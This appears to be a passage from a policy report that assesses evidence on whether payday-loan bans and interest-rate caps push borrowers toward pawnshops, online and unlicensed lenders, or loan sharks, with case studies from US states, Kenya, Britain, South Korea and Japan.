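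Sources disagree about whether Ohio's law ended payday loans. Quartz says it did, but according to Dasgupta and Mason, payday lenders got around the law by operating under the state's Mortgage Lending Act and Small Loan Act. Much of the growth in small-loan and second-mortgage licences may therefore have come from payday lenders switching licences. Ramirez similarly suggests that the law may have moved firms from one industry to another without changing how they behaved. Bhutta and colleagues do not count Ohio as having introduced a ban, because of reports that the state did not enforce it.

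If so, the displacement rate and the relative harm in Ohio may both have been close to 1, since customers were getting much the same loan from the same shop. The law would have achieved little, but it would not have made things worse.

The increase in pawnbrokers is harder to explain as relabelling and fits the results from Arizona. But licence numbers measure businesses, not customers or loans, and the recession at the time could have increased demand for pawn loans anyway. Ohio also caps pawnshop interest at 72% a year, well below the nearly 400% payday lenders had charged, so a borrower who switched would usually have paid a lower rate.

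### Interest caps in Illinois and the Dakotas

More recent studies use credit-bureau data to track how much people owe. *Less for You, More for Me* (Chakrabarti, Garcia and colleagues, 2025), a New York Fed study, examines the 36% rate caps introduced in South Dakota in 2016 and in Illinois and North Dakota in 2021. It uses records of nearly four million households to compare these states with seven that had no such cap. The caps covered payday, instalment and car-title lenders but exempted banks and credit unions.

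The researchers divided borrowers into ten equal groups by credit score. They measured how the gap between the riskiest tenth and everyone else in the same zip code changed after a cap, then compared this with the change in the other states. Relative to other borrowers, the riskiest tenth's debts, excluding mortgages and student loans, fell by about $1,670. Their number of credit accounts fell by 0.65, about 20% of the average for all borrowers.

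The paper gives two percentages for the $1,670 fall in debt. The first, 14.7%, is the fall divided by the average debt of all borrowers in the study, $11,308. The second, 16.9%, appears in the introduction without a calculation. It is close to, but doesn't match, the 17.3% that results from dividing by the average debt of the riskiest tenth, $9,641. Liberty Street Economics reports a simple before-and-after fall of about 8% in the three states, and a fall of about $2,000 relative to the comparison states by the fifth quarter after a cap.

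The results for individual states are much weaker. Debt among the riskiest tenth fell by $1,039 in North Dakota and by $447 in Illinois, where the result was only weakly significant. In South Dakota it rose by $120, which is indistinguishable from no change. None of the three states had a fall as large as the combined estimate, which is odd if that estimate is roughly their average. The combined calculation uses all eight years of data from the comparison states, while the separate ones use only the quarters around each cap.

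In another check, Chakrabarti and colleagues left out 2020 and later years to avoid the effects of the pandemic. That leaves South Dakota as the only state with a cap in force, yet the estimated fall in recorded debt is $2,043. The result for South Dakota therefore ranges from a large fall to a slight rise, depending on the comparison period. There is reasonable evidence that the riskiest borrowers ended up with less recorded debt, particularly in North Dakota, but the size of the fall is very uncertain.

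The caps had an estimated effect close to zero on missed payments among the riskiest tenth, 57% of whom had an account at least 90 days overdue. The margin of error is about 6 percentage points either way, so the caps may have modestly reduced missed payments. The credit records also wouldn't show whether someone had stopped falling behind on payday loans, which lenders don't usually report to credit bureaus, or had started using a pawnshop.

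That gap also makes it unlikely that the $1,670 is mainly payday loans. The figure is an average across everyone in the riskiest tenth, including people who never used a payday lender, yet it is more than four times the size of a typical payday loan. Larger instalment loans probably make up more of it than payday loans do.

Somewhat safer borrowers got more credit. Debts rose by about 9% in the third tenth, 11% in the fourth and 8% in the fifth, relative to people with better scores. As a result, total debt in the three states hardly changed. Liberty Street Economics suggests that some lenders with limited capital had concentrated on risky customers because those loans were the most profitable, then moved to somewhat safer customers once a cap made the loans unprofitable. This shift doesn't appear when Chakrabarti and colleagues analyse each state separately, though they suggest that a single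 state may provide too little data to detect it.

*Credit for me but not for thee* (Bolen, Elliehausen and Miller, 2023) studied the Illinois cap's effect on one type of loan, the unsecured instalment loan. It compared Illinois with neighbouring Missouri, which has no cap, over the two quarters before the cap and the two quarters after. The number of loans to borrowers with credit scores below 600 fell by 38% relative to Missouri's trend. Their average size rose by 35%, so the total amount lent to this group fell by only about 14%.

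Each loan has fixed costs, so a rate cap would be expected to push lenders toward larger loans. Bolen and colleagues cite an estimate that a loan has to be about $2,900 to break even at 36%. After the cap, the average loan from finance companies to these borrowers rose from $1,940 to $2,938. Some people who wanted a small loan may have taken a bigger one. The studies that count borrowers or loans would not detect this.

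Banks and credit unions, which the cap did not cover, offset about 3% of the 20,797 loans that disappeared from other lenders. Banks lent to more high-risk borrowers, making 1,746 additional loans, but credit unions made 1,175 fewer, for a net increase of 571. These figures compare Illinois before and after the cap, without the Missouri comparison.

Bolen and colleagues also found 16% more loans to people with credit scores of 650 or above, which broadly agrees with the New York Fed's finding that safer borrowers gained. But when they repeated the analysis county by county, they could not distinguish this gain from zero, while the fall in loans to high-risk borrowers remained clear.

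To find out how people coped, the paper uses a survey by the Online Lenders Alliance, a trade group. The alliance emailed about 38,860 customers of four lenders that had left Illinois and received 699 replies (under 2%). Of those who replied, 39% said their finances had got worse since their lender stopped offering loans, and 11% said they had improved. About 30% had borrowed from family or friends, and between 9% and 14% had pawned something. Another trade group, the American Financial Services Association, supplied the credit data, though the researchers say they had full control of the study. The survey is much weaker evidence than the credit data, because people who miss a lender are more likely to answer an email about losing it.

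### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they measure different substitutes. Pawnshop loans can replace payday loans at any time of year, while refund loans were mostly useful for clearing old debts. The increase in pawning that Bhutta and colleagues found is therefore consistent with the drop in refund loans that Galperin and Weaver found. Neither measure alone shows whether total borrowing rose or fell.

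The studies also cover different borrowers and loans. Only about 3% of households used payday loans where they were legal. The New York Fed followed everyone in the riskiest tenth of borrowers, while Bolen and colleagues counted instalment loans that averaged nearly $2,000. The New York Fed's results mostly show how a 36% cap affects larger loans and cannot be used to calculate how many payday borrowers moved elsewhere.

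The effect on overdrafts in particular depends on when it is measured. Zinman surveyed people soon after Oregon's law took effect, when borrowers had had little time to adjust. Bhutta and colleagues found that account closures increased after the bans but that this increase was gone within about three years, while the increase in pawnshop use lasted longer. The laws also differed in strictness. Oregon still allowed some payday lending, and lenders in Ohio found a way around that state's law.

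The best-supported finding is that mainstream lenders do not replace the lost payday loans. It appears in credit-bureau records from two separate groups of states, about a decade apart. Two national surveys and Ohio's licences provide evidence that pawnshops grow, but both surveys include Arizona, and the first survey's result depends heavily on it. Some borrowing also seems to stop, especially among households with incomes below $50,000, but this is harder to establish because people who no longer appear in these records may be borrowing from relatives or unrecorded lenders.

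These results do not suggest that payday bans usually backfire by moving borrowers to pawnshops. If about 57 households start using a pawnshop for every 100 that stop using payday loans, the break-even condition implies that the move would increase total harm only if a pawn loan were at least 1.75 times as harmful as a payday loan. That could be true for someone who loses a wedding ring or work tools, but it is unlikely on average because pawn loans are typically smaller and cheaper per dollar. Overdrafts are a more plausible way for a ban to leave people worse off, since they often cost more than the payday loans they replace, but the studies disagree about whether bans increase them.

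## Exempt, online and offshore lenders

Most of the displaced borrowing described so far went to a different product, such as a pawnshop loan. An AI user who loses one service, however, can often switch easily to a similar foreign one. The closest equivalent in lending is a rule that applies to some lenders while others keep offering nearly the same loan.

### Kenya's exempt phone lender

Kenya introduced such a rule almost by accident in September 2016, when it capped bank lending rates at four percentage points above the central bank's base rate, or about 14.5% a year. Banks had been charging around 18% on secured loans and far more on small 30-day loans taken out by mobile phone. Kenya Commercial Bank (KCB) had to cut its monthly charge on these phone loans from 6% to 1.1%, and Equity Bank had to cut its own from as much as 9%.

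The largest phone-loan service, M-Shwari, kept charging 7.5% a month. The cap did not apply because the bank behind M-Shwari had called the charge a "facilitation fee" instead of interest when it applied for approval. A borrower who needed 1,000 shillings for a month now paid 75 shillings to M-Shwari, or 11 to KCB if KCB would lend. Phone lenders that took no deposits, such as Tala and Branch, were also exempt.

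Narayanan, Suri and Bharadwaj (2026), in *Interest Rate Caps, Competition, and Strategic Borrowing*, followed almost 10,000 M-Shwari customers day by day. They used a regression discontinuity design, fitting one trend line to the 46 days before the cap and another to the 46 days after it. The gap between the two lines on 14 September, when the cap took effect, is its estimated effect. Any steady growth in borrowing that was already under way would appear in the slope of the lines and would not create a gap.

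The method assumes that nothing else affecting M-Shwari loans changed on the same day, but the same law also made every bank pay savers about 6.2% a year, up from 2–5% at M-Shwari. Customers who save with M-Shwari get higher credit limits, so the better savings rate alone could have led to some extra borrowing. But it gave nobody a reason to prefer M-Shwari to KCB, because both now paid the same rate.

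On a typical day before the cap, 1.8% of the customers had an M-Shwari loan. The cap raised that share by 0.185 percentage points, or about 10%. The daily chance of taking out a first loan rose by about 70%, but from only about one in a thousand.

The increase was largest among risky borrowers. The share of customers with a loan rose by 0.27 points in the quarter with the lowest credit scores, and by 0.08 points in the quarter with the highest, which is indistinguishable from no change. Narayanan and colleagues conclude that safer customers were leaving for the cheaper capped loans, while riskier ones came to M-Shwari because the capped banks now refused them. The difference in price makes this plausible, but they had loan records only from M-Shwari. They could not see whether customers moved to KCB or were refused there, and their account of the other banks' stricter screening relies partly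 on conversations with a lender.

M-Shwari also changed its terms, raising the credit limits of the safest quarter of customers by about 117 shillings, while the limits of the riskiest quarter fell by about 42. The average limit across all customers had been 767 shillings. M-Shwari seems to have competed for the customers who could leave and offered less to those who couldn't. Customers it had originally refused a loan became more likely to keep savings there, probably to earn a higher limit.

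The study's estimated market shares allow a rough guess at the displacement rate, which the study doesn't measure. Before the cap, M-Shwari made 50% of the loans to low-score borrowers and its capped competitors made 7%. Afterwards, M-Shwari made 52% and the competitors made none. If the total number of loans stayed about the same, M-Shwari replaced two of every seven lost loans, a rate of about 0.3. This figure is very uncertain because of rounding alone, and it leaves out borrowers who went to Tala or to relatives.

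The relative harm was probably close to 1. A borrower whom KCB turned away paid 7.5% a month at M-Shwari, up from 6% at KCB, and a former Equity customer may have paid less than before. M-Shwari was also a licensed bank's product, so borrowers who moved there were still using a regulated lender.

Narayanan and colleagues built a model to estimate what would have happened without the exemption. It has two lenders, M-Shwari and a competitor. Each lender decides whom to serve and how much to lend, and borrowers choose between the offers. The table gives the model's index of how much borrowers benefit from the available loans.

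| Borrowers | Before the cap | Cap with M-Shwari exempt | Cap on both lenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.62 |
| Low credit score | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| High credit score | 1.15 | 1.16 | 1.30 |

On these figures, the outside lender made the cap less harmful because risky borrowers could still get loans. Safer borrowers would have preferred a cap on all lenders.

However, the zero for low-score borrowers rests on the assumption that M-Shwari, once capped, would refuse everyone its competitor refused. This is reasonable, since a lender earning 1.2% a month can't absorb many defaults, but it accounts for most of the gap between 0.97 and 0.62. The index also treats any loan a person chooses as good for them. Someone who thinks many of these borrowers are stuck in debt would see the loss of some loans as a benefit.

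### Online lenders in states that ban payday loans

American online lenders are harder for regulators to reach than M-Shwari was. An online payday lender deposits the loan in the borrower's bank account and withdraws the repayment on payday, so it needs no shop in the borrower's state. Pew Charitable Trusts' *States Facing Increased Risk From Online Lending* (2015) describes how such lenders claim to be exempt from state law. Some hold a licence only in their home state and argue that that state's rules govern all their loans. Others belong to a Native American tribe, or work with one, and claim the tribe's immunity from state law, while some incorporate abroad.

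The most widely quoted estimate of how many borrowers go to these lenders comes from *Payday Lending in America* (2012), a report by the Pew Charitable Trusts, an American research and policy nonprofit. In 2011, Pew asked 33,576 adults by telephone whether they had used a payday loan in the past five years. In the strictest states 2.9% had, compared with 6.3% in moderately regulated states and 6.6% in the most permissive. Pew concluded that where there are no payday shops, only 5 of every 100 would-be borrowers get a payday loan online or from another source, such as an employer, and the other 95 go without one.

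That is a displacement rate of 0.05, far below the roughly 0.57 for pawnshops. The two figures are compatible because the 95 who go without a payday loan include anyone who pawned something instead.

The 5% figure seems to come from comparing states. NCLC cites research finding that 1.58% of adults had borrowed online in states without payday shops, compared with 1.37% in states with high-cost payday lending. If about 5% of adults use payday shops where they exist, the 0.21-point difference equals about 4% of those users. A comparison at a single point in time is weaker evidence than before-and-after studies of payday bans, because the strict states may have had less demand to begin with. The five-year window also includes loans that people took out before a recent ban.

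The survey also asked 451 payday shop customers what they would do without the loans. Cutting back on expenses such as food and clothing was the choice of 81%, and majorities said they would delay bills, borrow from family or friends, or sell or pawn possessions. Borrowing from a bank or credit union was the choice of 44%, but the credit records show no such increase after real bans.

These answers can't show how many people would borrow online. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Survey Methodology* (2012), interviewers asked people to imagine that "short-term loans of any kind no longer existed", and did not offer online borrowing as an option. Consumer Finance Monitor's *More on the Pew Payday Loan Study* (2013), a critique on a law firm's blog, objects to this omission and notes that people often deny to surveyors that they have taken payday loans.

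The survey report found about as many payday complaints per resident in strict states as in permissive ones, and Consumer Finance Monitor also asks where the complaints in strict states come from if so few people there borrow. With 2.9% of adults borrowing instead of about 6.5%, equal complaints per resident would mean more than twice as many per borrower. One possibility is that people are hiding their online loans, which would imply a higher displacement rate. Another is that the few loans in those states cause more trouble, which would imply a higher relative harm.

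Lenders' records suggest that hidden borrowing is not the main explanation. *Online Payday and Installment Loans* (Nuñez, Schaberg and colleagues, 2016) used data that lenders reported to a specialist credit bureau on 881,512 people who received loans in 2014. Online borrowing was much lower in states that ban payday shops. But one group of customers borrowed mostly from tribal lenders and was more likely to live in a restrictive state. Lenders that avoid regulators may also avoid credit bureaus, so the data could miss some of the worst lenders.

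The opposing evidence comes mainly from Policis, a British research consultancy. Policis estimated that unlicensed lenders made 59% of small online loans in the United States in 2012, according to Fair4All Finance's *Learnings for the UK from international experience of credit market reform*. It also found that unlicensed lenders dominate online lending in restrictive states, according to The Washington Times (2015). Banking Day's *Policis sees the wild side in payday lending* quotes the consultancy's conclusion that demand is diverted "from the regulated to the unregulated sector".

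Unlicensed lenders can make a large share of online loans even when a ban moves few borrowers online. Suppose that in a state without a ban, 50 of every 1,000 adults use licensed payday shops and 14 borrow online, 7 from licensed lenders and 7 from unlicensed ones. After a ban, 16 borrow online, all from unlicensed lenders. Online borrowing has grown by only 2 people, but unlicensed lenders have gained 9. Since the ban stopped 57 people from using licensed lenders, the displacement rate is about 0.16. An estimate that counts only the growth in online borrowing would put the rate at 0.04, because it misses people who already borrowed online and switched to an unlicensed lender.

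Much of the unlicensed market is unrelated to bans, however. *Payday borrowing and household outcomes* (Baugh, 2015) notes that in the 35 states where payday loans were legal, an online lender generally needed a licence from each state and seldom had one. The paper also cites an estimate that online loans grew from 10% of payday lending in 2006 to 33% in 2013. Unlicensed lenders could have grown a great deal over those years simply because borrowing was moving online.

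Unlicensed lenders compete with legal ones in Maine, which allows payday loans. Licensed lenders made about 60,600 of these loans there in 2020. The Maine Bureau of Consumer Credit Protection's *Short-Term, Small-Dollar Loan Study* (2021) lists a dozen complaints from 2020 and 2021 about lenders tied to indigenous communities, including one in Quebec. The annual rates, where recorded, range from 608% to 780%. At 780%, borrowing $250 for two weeks costs about $75, compared with a legal maximum of $25 in Maine. Several lenders waived the remaining debt or offered to settle after the customer complained, while others ignored the bureau's first letter.

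Complaint counts are a poor way to compare lenders, because they depend on how many customers each lender has and who knows where to complain. *Predatory Loans & Predatory Loan Complaints*, by the American consumer group PIRG, counts nearly 10,000 complaints about payday loans to the federal regulator in under three years. More than half concerned 15 companies, which included both ordinary payday shops and lenders claiming tribal status.

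Judging by prices in Maine, a loan from an unlicensed lender can cost about three times as much as a legal one, and some of these lenders are much harder to hold to account. But under the break-even condition, at a displacement rate of 0.16, a ban raises total harm only if the outside loans are more than six times as harmful as legal ones. At 0.05, they would have to be 20 times as harmful. A ban would therefore backfire in this way only if online lenders were much worse than payday shops, or far more common than either the survey or the lenders' records suggest.

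### Renting a bank's name

Payday lenders also found a way to keep their shops open after a state banned their loans. An American bank can generally charge customers in other states any rate its home state allows, so a payday lender could find a bank in a state with no rate cap and have that bank named as the lender on the contract. The payday company still found the customer, collected the debt and kept most of the money. Critics call this "rent-a-bank".

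North Carolina's law permitting payday loans expired in 2001, but some chains kept lending through out-of-state banks until they settled with the state's attorney general in 2006. A study that treated 2001 as the start of the ban would have found little displacement, because many borrowers could still use the same shop.

Georgia banned these partnerships in 2004, with penalties of up to a year in prison and a $5,000 fine. Its legislature found that payday companies were disguising their loans as bank loans while taking most of the revenue. Fox Business' *Rates of usage for payday loans, listed by state* gives 2012 survey results in which 3% of adults in Georgia had used a payday loan in the previous five years, compared with 7% in neighbouring Alabama and Florida. This suggests that the law worked, although Georgia may already have differed from its neighbours before 2004.

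Some lenders in Georgia used other gaps in the law. *Skirting the Law* (2016), a congressional report, describes lenders partnering with tribes to get around the bans in Georgia, Arizona and Maryland, after federal regulators had shut down the earlier partnerships with banks. Georgia also still allowed loans secured on a borrower's car. According to NCLC, the state had 755 car-title lending locations in 2018, which could charge up to 300% a year. Borrowers risk losing their cars, so a shift to these loans may be more harmful than the move to pawnshops. Nobody seems to have measured how many former payday customers took such loans.

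Illinois tried to close several gaps with a 2021 act. Its 36% cap covers anyone who "offers or makes a loan to a consumer in Illinois", so it applies to an online lender in Utah as well as a shop in Chicago. The act also prohibits bank partnerships and other structures designed to evade the cap. It does not cover residents who travel to another state to borrow, but Bolen and colleagues found no sign that people in border counties had better access to instalment loans than people further inside the state.

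Licensed online lenders seem to have complied with the law, and at least four left the state. The exempt banks and credit unions replaced hardly any of the lost loans to high-risk borrowers, unlike M-Shwari in Kenya. M-Shwari already specialised in small, expensive loans to people without a credit history, while few Illinois banks wanted such customers. An exemption leads to displacement only if the exempt supplier is willing to serve the people the rule cuts off.

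The effect on tribal and offshore lenders in Illinois is unknown, because credit records exclude lenders that do not report their loans. Maine passed a similar law in 2021. It treats a company as the lender if "the totality of the circumstances" indicates that it is, whatever the contract says. The law took effect in October, and in early November the state received two more complaints about loans from unlicensed tribal lenders, with annual rates of 720% and about 778%. The loans may have predated the law, and a few weeks is too short a time to judge its effect.

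### Cutting lenders off from the banking system

In many states, a payday loan that breaks state law is void, so the lender can't sue to collect it. This matters less to an online lender that can withdraw money directly from the borrower's account. In 2013, the US Department of Justice tried to stop such withdrawals through Operation Choke Point, a campaign that pressed banks to drop unlicensed payday lenders as customers. Without a bank account, a lender couldn't pay out loans or collect repayments.

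Baugh identified 39 online payday lenders in the bank records of people who used a budgeting app, and found that 26 of the lenders stopped lending. The study compares customers of the closed lenders with people who had borrowed only from lenders that stayed open. Online borrowing by customers of the closed lenders fell from about $250 a month to about $50. In the 15 states where payday loans were illegal, the average fell from $250 to about $10.

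Few of these borrowers found another online lender, even though some large ones were still operating and borrowers in the ban states had already got around one restriction by borrowing online. Baugh attributes this to a lack of lenders still willing to make illegal loans. A foreign AI company that sells API access has a similar weakness if it depends on card payments, but someone running a downloaded model needs no payment system.

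Other figures from around this time also point to a decline. The Center for Responsible Lending, an advocacy group, reports that credit checks for online payday loans halved after state and federal regulators took action. In Montana, complaints about payday lenders fell from 103 in 2013 to 7 in 2016. NCLC interprets the earlier complaints as a temporary adjustment to the state's 2010 cap. But Operation Choke Point began in August 2013, so the closure of the lenders could explain the fall just as well. If it does, the problem in Montana might have continued without federal enforcement.

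The bank records also give some idea of how harmful the online loans had been. In the ban states, customers of the closed lenders bounced 17% fewer cheques and spent 3% more on consumption than the comparison predicted, and both changes lasted at least six quarters. The heaviest borrowers gained the most, and light borrowers showed no change. An online lender may try several times to withdraw a repayment from an empty account, and each attempt can trigger a fee. The study could not identify loans from payday shops, so some of these customers may have gone to a shop across the state line.

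## Evidence on illegal moneylenders

Operation Choke Point could shut down online lenders because they needed bank accounts, and researchers could measure the result because bank transactions leave records. A loan shark who lends and collects cash in person leaves hardly any records. The claim that interest caps drive borrowers to criminals is therefore very hard to test.

A good test would compare the number of people using illegal lenders before and after a change in a cap on loan costs, and allow for any existing trend. Most published figures cover only one point in time. If 2% of adults used illegal lenders before a cap and 2.4% did afterwards, the increase to explain is 0.4 percentage points, but people often quote the whole 2.4% as if the cap had caused it.

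A cap also changes which loans count as illegal. A loan at 50% interest is legal until a 36% cap takes effect and illegal afterward, even if the lender, borrower and terms stay the same.

### Britain's million borrowers

The Adam Smith Institute claims that lending restrictions push borrowers to criminals. It bases this on a 2022 estimate by the Centre for Social Justice, another British think tank, that 1.08 million people were in debt to loan sharks. The estimate comes from the 2.4% who said they had borrowed from "someone locally who charged interest" outside the conventional banking sector. That percentage must refer to adults, since 1.08 million is 2.4% of 45 million.

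The quoted wording could include a neighbour who asked for a little extra back, or perhaps a licensed doorstep lender. It also sets no time limit, so some of these people may have repaid their loans long ago. But people who are afraid of their lender may not admit to the loan. The true number could be well above or below a million.

Even an accurate count would not show that regulation was responsible, because there is no comparable earlier figure. *The Effects of Policy Interventions to Limit Illegal Money Lending* (Leong, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that around 1% of British households owed money to an illegal lender in 2004. That estimate counts households rather than people, so the difference between the two figures is weak evidence of a trend.

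The same paper cites a finding that illegal lending was 2.5 times as common in Germany as in Britain, and three times as common in France. Britain had no general interest cap at the time, and the other two countries did. The comparison is limited evidence against caps, since a doorstep loan that was legal in Britain could be illegal in France because of its price. The countries also differ in many other ways that affect borrowing, such as welfare payments and access to banks.

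In January 2015, Britain capped interest and fees on payday loans at 0.8% a day, and total charges at the amount borrowed. The regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, reviewed the cap in 2017 and found no evidence that people who were refused payday loans had become more likely to use illegal lenders. This is some evidence against a large shift to illegal lenders, though borrowers have reasons to hide such loans from a regulator.

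### Raising the cap in the United States

In the early 1900s, many American states capped interest at around 6% a year. At that rate, a $25 loan for one month earned the lender 12.5 cents, which would not have covered the cost of the paperwork. But lenders in the big cities openly charged wage earners 10% a month or more. They often described the loan as a purchase of the borrower's future wages, and if the borrower fell behind, they threatened to tell the employer. These office lenders, the original "loan sharks", seldom used violence.

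The Russell Sage Foundation, a New York charity that studied poverty, concluded that the low caps were keeping honest lenders out of the market. In 1916 it published the Uniform Small Loan Law, a model for states to adopt. Licensed lenders could charge 3.5% a month, or 42% a year, on loans of up to $300, with no additional fees. A lender could now earn about 88 cents a month on the $25 loan. By the early 1930s, roughly half the states had adopted some version of the law.

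Historians disagree about how well licensed lending worked against loan sharks. Some argue that licensed lenders undercut the loan sharks and took much of their business. Others point out that licensed lenders preferred larger loans to people with steady jobs, so illegal lenders kept many of the smallest loans, particularly in the South. The political scientist Robert Mayer argued in 2012 that violent loan sharks became common only after states had raised their interest rate caps, which is the opposite of what critics of caps would predict.

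The timing does not show what effect the law had. Credit unions were growing during the same years and could have replaced some loan sharks even without the law. Gangsters may also have moved into lending because they lost their income from alcohol when Prohibition ended in 1933.

### South Korea lowers its cap

South Korea made a similar bargain with its moneylenders in 2002, then gradually withdrew it. *불법 사금융의 제도권 유입방안* (최, 조 and 유, 2025), a report on bringing illegal lending into the regulated system, describes this history. After the 1997 financial crisis, many Koreans could no longer borrow from banks and turned to private moneylenders. The 2002 law made these lenders register and capped their rates at 66% a year. Later governments lowered the cap repeatedly, including from 27.9% to 24% in 2018 and to 20% in July 2021.

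Moneylenders say they cannot break even at a 20% interest rate. Lee and Song, in *Side Effects Every Time the Maximum Interest Rate Is Lowered*, put moneylenders' costs at about 23% of the loan, made up of 6% for funding, 10% for bad debts and 7% for operations. Before the 2021 cut to the maximum rate, nearly 96% of personal credit from the ten largest moneylenders had a rate of 20% or more. The largest active lenders had already become more selective, as the share of their customers with poor credit fell from 64.5% in 2018 to 52.8% in 2020.

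The table sets the number of people borrowing from registered moneylenders beside the best-known estimates of how many borrowers newly turned to illegal ones. The 2020 count of legal borrowers comes from Cho (2020), in *Shrinking Private Loan Industry... 200,000 Users Lost in Six Months*, and the later ones from Asia Economy's *Pawnshop Industry Facing Recession... Are Ordinary People Turning to Illegal Private Loans?*

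| Year | Legal cap | Borrowers at registered moneylenders, mid-year | Estimated new users of illegal lenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 24% | 1,575,000 | – |
| 2021 | 24%, then 20% from July | 1,230,000 | 37,000–56,000 |
| 2022 | 20% | 1,064,000 | 39,000–71,000 |
| 2023 | 20% | 848,000 | 53,000–91,000 |

Legal borrowing kept falling after the 2021 cut, but more slowly than before. The registered lenders lost 345,000 borrowers (22%) in the year to mid-2021 and 166,000 (13%) in the following year. Some of the earlier fall may have come from lenders preparing for the lower cap, which the government was already planning in November 2020.

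Kwon, in *Up to 38,000 Illegal Private Loan Borrowers After Maximum Interest Rate Reduction*, reports on a study by the Korea Institute of Finance. The institute looked for people who had stopped borrowing from both moneylenders and mainstream lenders after the maximum interest rate was cut, but who still seemed to want credit. It estimated that 18,000 to 38,000 of them went to illegal lenders between June 2021 and June 2022. The government had forecast 39,000, and its surveys had put the number at 38,000 after an earlier cut in 2018.

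Dividing the institute's estimate by the 166,000 borrowers the registered lenders lost gives a rough displacement rate of 0.11 to 0.23. Some of the 166,000 had moved to a bank or repaid their debts, and leaving them out would raise the rate. But the researchers had no records from loan sharks, so they had to infer that people who disappeared from legal credit had moved to illegal lenders.

The institute attributes the fall in legal borrowing more to moneylenders leaving the business than to the 2021 cut. Several large firms had stopped making new loans in 2019 and 2020, and the biggest, Rush & Cash, stopped in December 2022. The two causes can overlap, though, since a lender may leave because it expects the cap to keep falling.

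*Maximum Legal Lending Rate Lowered to 20%* (2021), a notice from the FSC, Korea's financial regulator, describes two other measures introduced alongside the cap. The government offered new microloans to people with low incomes and poor credit, and it increased its monitoring of illegal lenders between July and October. Without these measures, the 20% cap might have sent more people to loan sharks.

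### How Korea's yearly estimates are made

The table's estimates of new users come from yearly surveys of people with poor credit. Two Asia Economy articles report them: *Up to 70,000 Illegal Private Loans Entered Last Year* covers 2021 and 2022, and *90,000 People Rejected by Licensed Lenders Turn to Illegal Private Loans* covers 2023. Both articles attribute the surveys to the Korea Inclusive Finance Agency, the state body that arranges microloans, but 최 and colleagues attribute them to 서민금융연구원, a separate research institute. The latter attribution seems more likely to be correct.

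Accounts of the method also differ. According to Asia Economy, the researchers combine credit-bureau data with lenders' loan approval rate and the share of refused borrowers who move to illegal lenders. 최 and colleagues write that the researchers work from the number of complaints about illegal debt collection.

If Asia Economy is right, the result depends heavily on the share of refused borrowers who go to illegal lenders. If moneylenders refuse 100,000 people in a year and half go to loan sharks, that is 50,000 people. In August 2024, 최 and colleagues ran their own survey of about 1,000 adults, asking how people raise money when they cannot get a loan. Illegal lenders were chosen by 14%, and at that rate 14,000 of the 100,000 would go to them. Respondents could choose several answers, and 42% chose public support, 39% family or friends, and 37% giving up on the loan. The research began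 as a project for the moneylenders' trade association, which would benefit from a higher figure for illegal lending.

The yearly surveys probably overstate the share of people who move to illegal lenders, because they cover only people who have used moneylenders or illegal lenders. They leave out anyone who was refused a first loan and gave up. The sample also shrank from 5,478 people in the survey for 2022 to 1,317 in the next one.

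If the estimates use complaints, they could rise only because more victims come forward. Complaints and enquiries about illegal lending grew from 8,043 in 2020 to 13,751 in 2023, according to Asia Economy's *Debt Collection Even to Daughter's Kindergarten Teacher"... Illegal Private Loan Victims Surge*. The government set up a task force against illegal lending in August 2022 and publicised its help for victims, so part of this growth is probably due to more victims reporting.

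The cap stayed at 20% after 2021, so a new cut cannot explain the rise in the estimates. But market interest rates rose, which made it more expensive for moneylenders to borrow the money they lend. When that happens, a fixed cap excludes more customers, just as a lower one would. This is why the people who compile the estimates want the cap to move with market rates.

Press reports also differ on what the survey for 2020 found. According to Song, in *Even with the Maximum Interest Rate Reduced, Financially Vulnerable Groups Reach Out*, 69.9% of borrowers whom moneylenders had refused then borrowed from illegal lenders above the legal rate, which would imply a displacement rate of about 0.7. Lee and Song report the same 69.9% as the share of respondents who paid more than the legal rate, which would not show how many refused borrowers turned to illegal lenders.

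The second reading is probably correct. In *Low-Credit Borrowers Driven to Loan Cliff by Government Failure*, Song reports that 68.4% of respondents to the next year's survey paid above the legal maximum. This is nearly identical to the earlier result, which suggests that both surveys asked the same question. The researchers probably put it only to people who had used illegal lenders, since registered lenders could not lawfully charge such rates.

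Of the 304 moneylender customers in the 2024 survey, 10.6% said they had used an illegal lender, and another 18.8% weren't sure whether theirs was registered. The true share who used an illegal lender could be anywhere from 11% to 29%.

A separate government survey estimated that the total number of people using illegal lenders fell from about 520,000 at the end of 2017 to about 410,000 at the end of 2018, the year of the first cut. This fall is compatible with the estimates of new users if 38,000 people started using illegal lenders that year and a larger number stopped. But anyone who claims that the 2018 cut increased illegal lending has to explain why the total fell.

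### How harmful are Korea's illegal loans?

At a displacement rate of 0.11 to 0.23, the 2021 cut would have increased total harm among the borrowers it excluded only if an illegal loan was at least four to nine times as harmful as a legal one. A difference that large is more plausible in Korea than it was for American pawnshops. About 12% of respondents in the surveys for 2020 and 2021 paid at least 240% a year, ten times the legal maximum, and about a third did in the survey for 2022. In the survey for 2021, 3.8% of respondents said that a family member had attempted suicide.

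Average prices are much less certain. Kim, in *Annual Interest Rate 145%... Illegal Private Loans 'Rampant'*, reports that the moneylenders' association analysed about 1,000 illegal loans made in 2019 and found an average rate of 145% a year. Song, in *Average Interest Rate of Illegal Private Loans Hits 401%*, reports an average of 401% for 2020. Illegal lenders are unlikely to have nearly tripled their prices in a year when the cap did not change. The average loan also shrank from 33.7 million won to 9.9 million, so the association was probably looking at a different mix of cases. Victims and the authorities supply these cases, so they would tend to include the worst loans.

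The 2021 cut also lowered interest rates by up to four percentage points for more than a million people who kept borrowing legally. At most 38,000 people moved to illegal lenders. The cut may have seriously harmed them and still done more good than harm overall, but the Korean figures aren't accurate enough to show whether the benefits outweighed the harm.

### Japan's reform of 2006–2010

Japan passed a similar reform in 2006, which took full effect in June 2010. It lowered the maximum interest rate from 29.2% to 20% and capped a person's total borrowing from moneylenders at a third of their annual income. Lee and Song report that the number of registered lenders fell by 73% between March 2009 and March 2020, to 1,647, and that Japan's financial regulator found a more than sevenfold increase in users of illegal lenders after 2010.

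Lee and Song don't give the starting number for the sevenfold increase, so it could be from 0.1% of adults to 0.7%, or from 1% to 7%. The result also depends on what the surveys counted. MSS's *貸金業利用者に関する調査・研究* (2026), the latest in a series of borrower surveys published by the regulator, uses a very broad definition of an unregistered lender. It includes loans between strangers on social media, cash advances disguised as purchases of future wages, and schemes that turn a credit card's shopping limit into cash. If the earlier surveys left some of these out, part of the increase would come from the change in definition.

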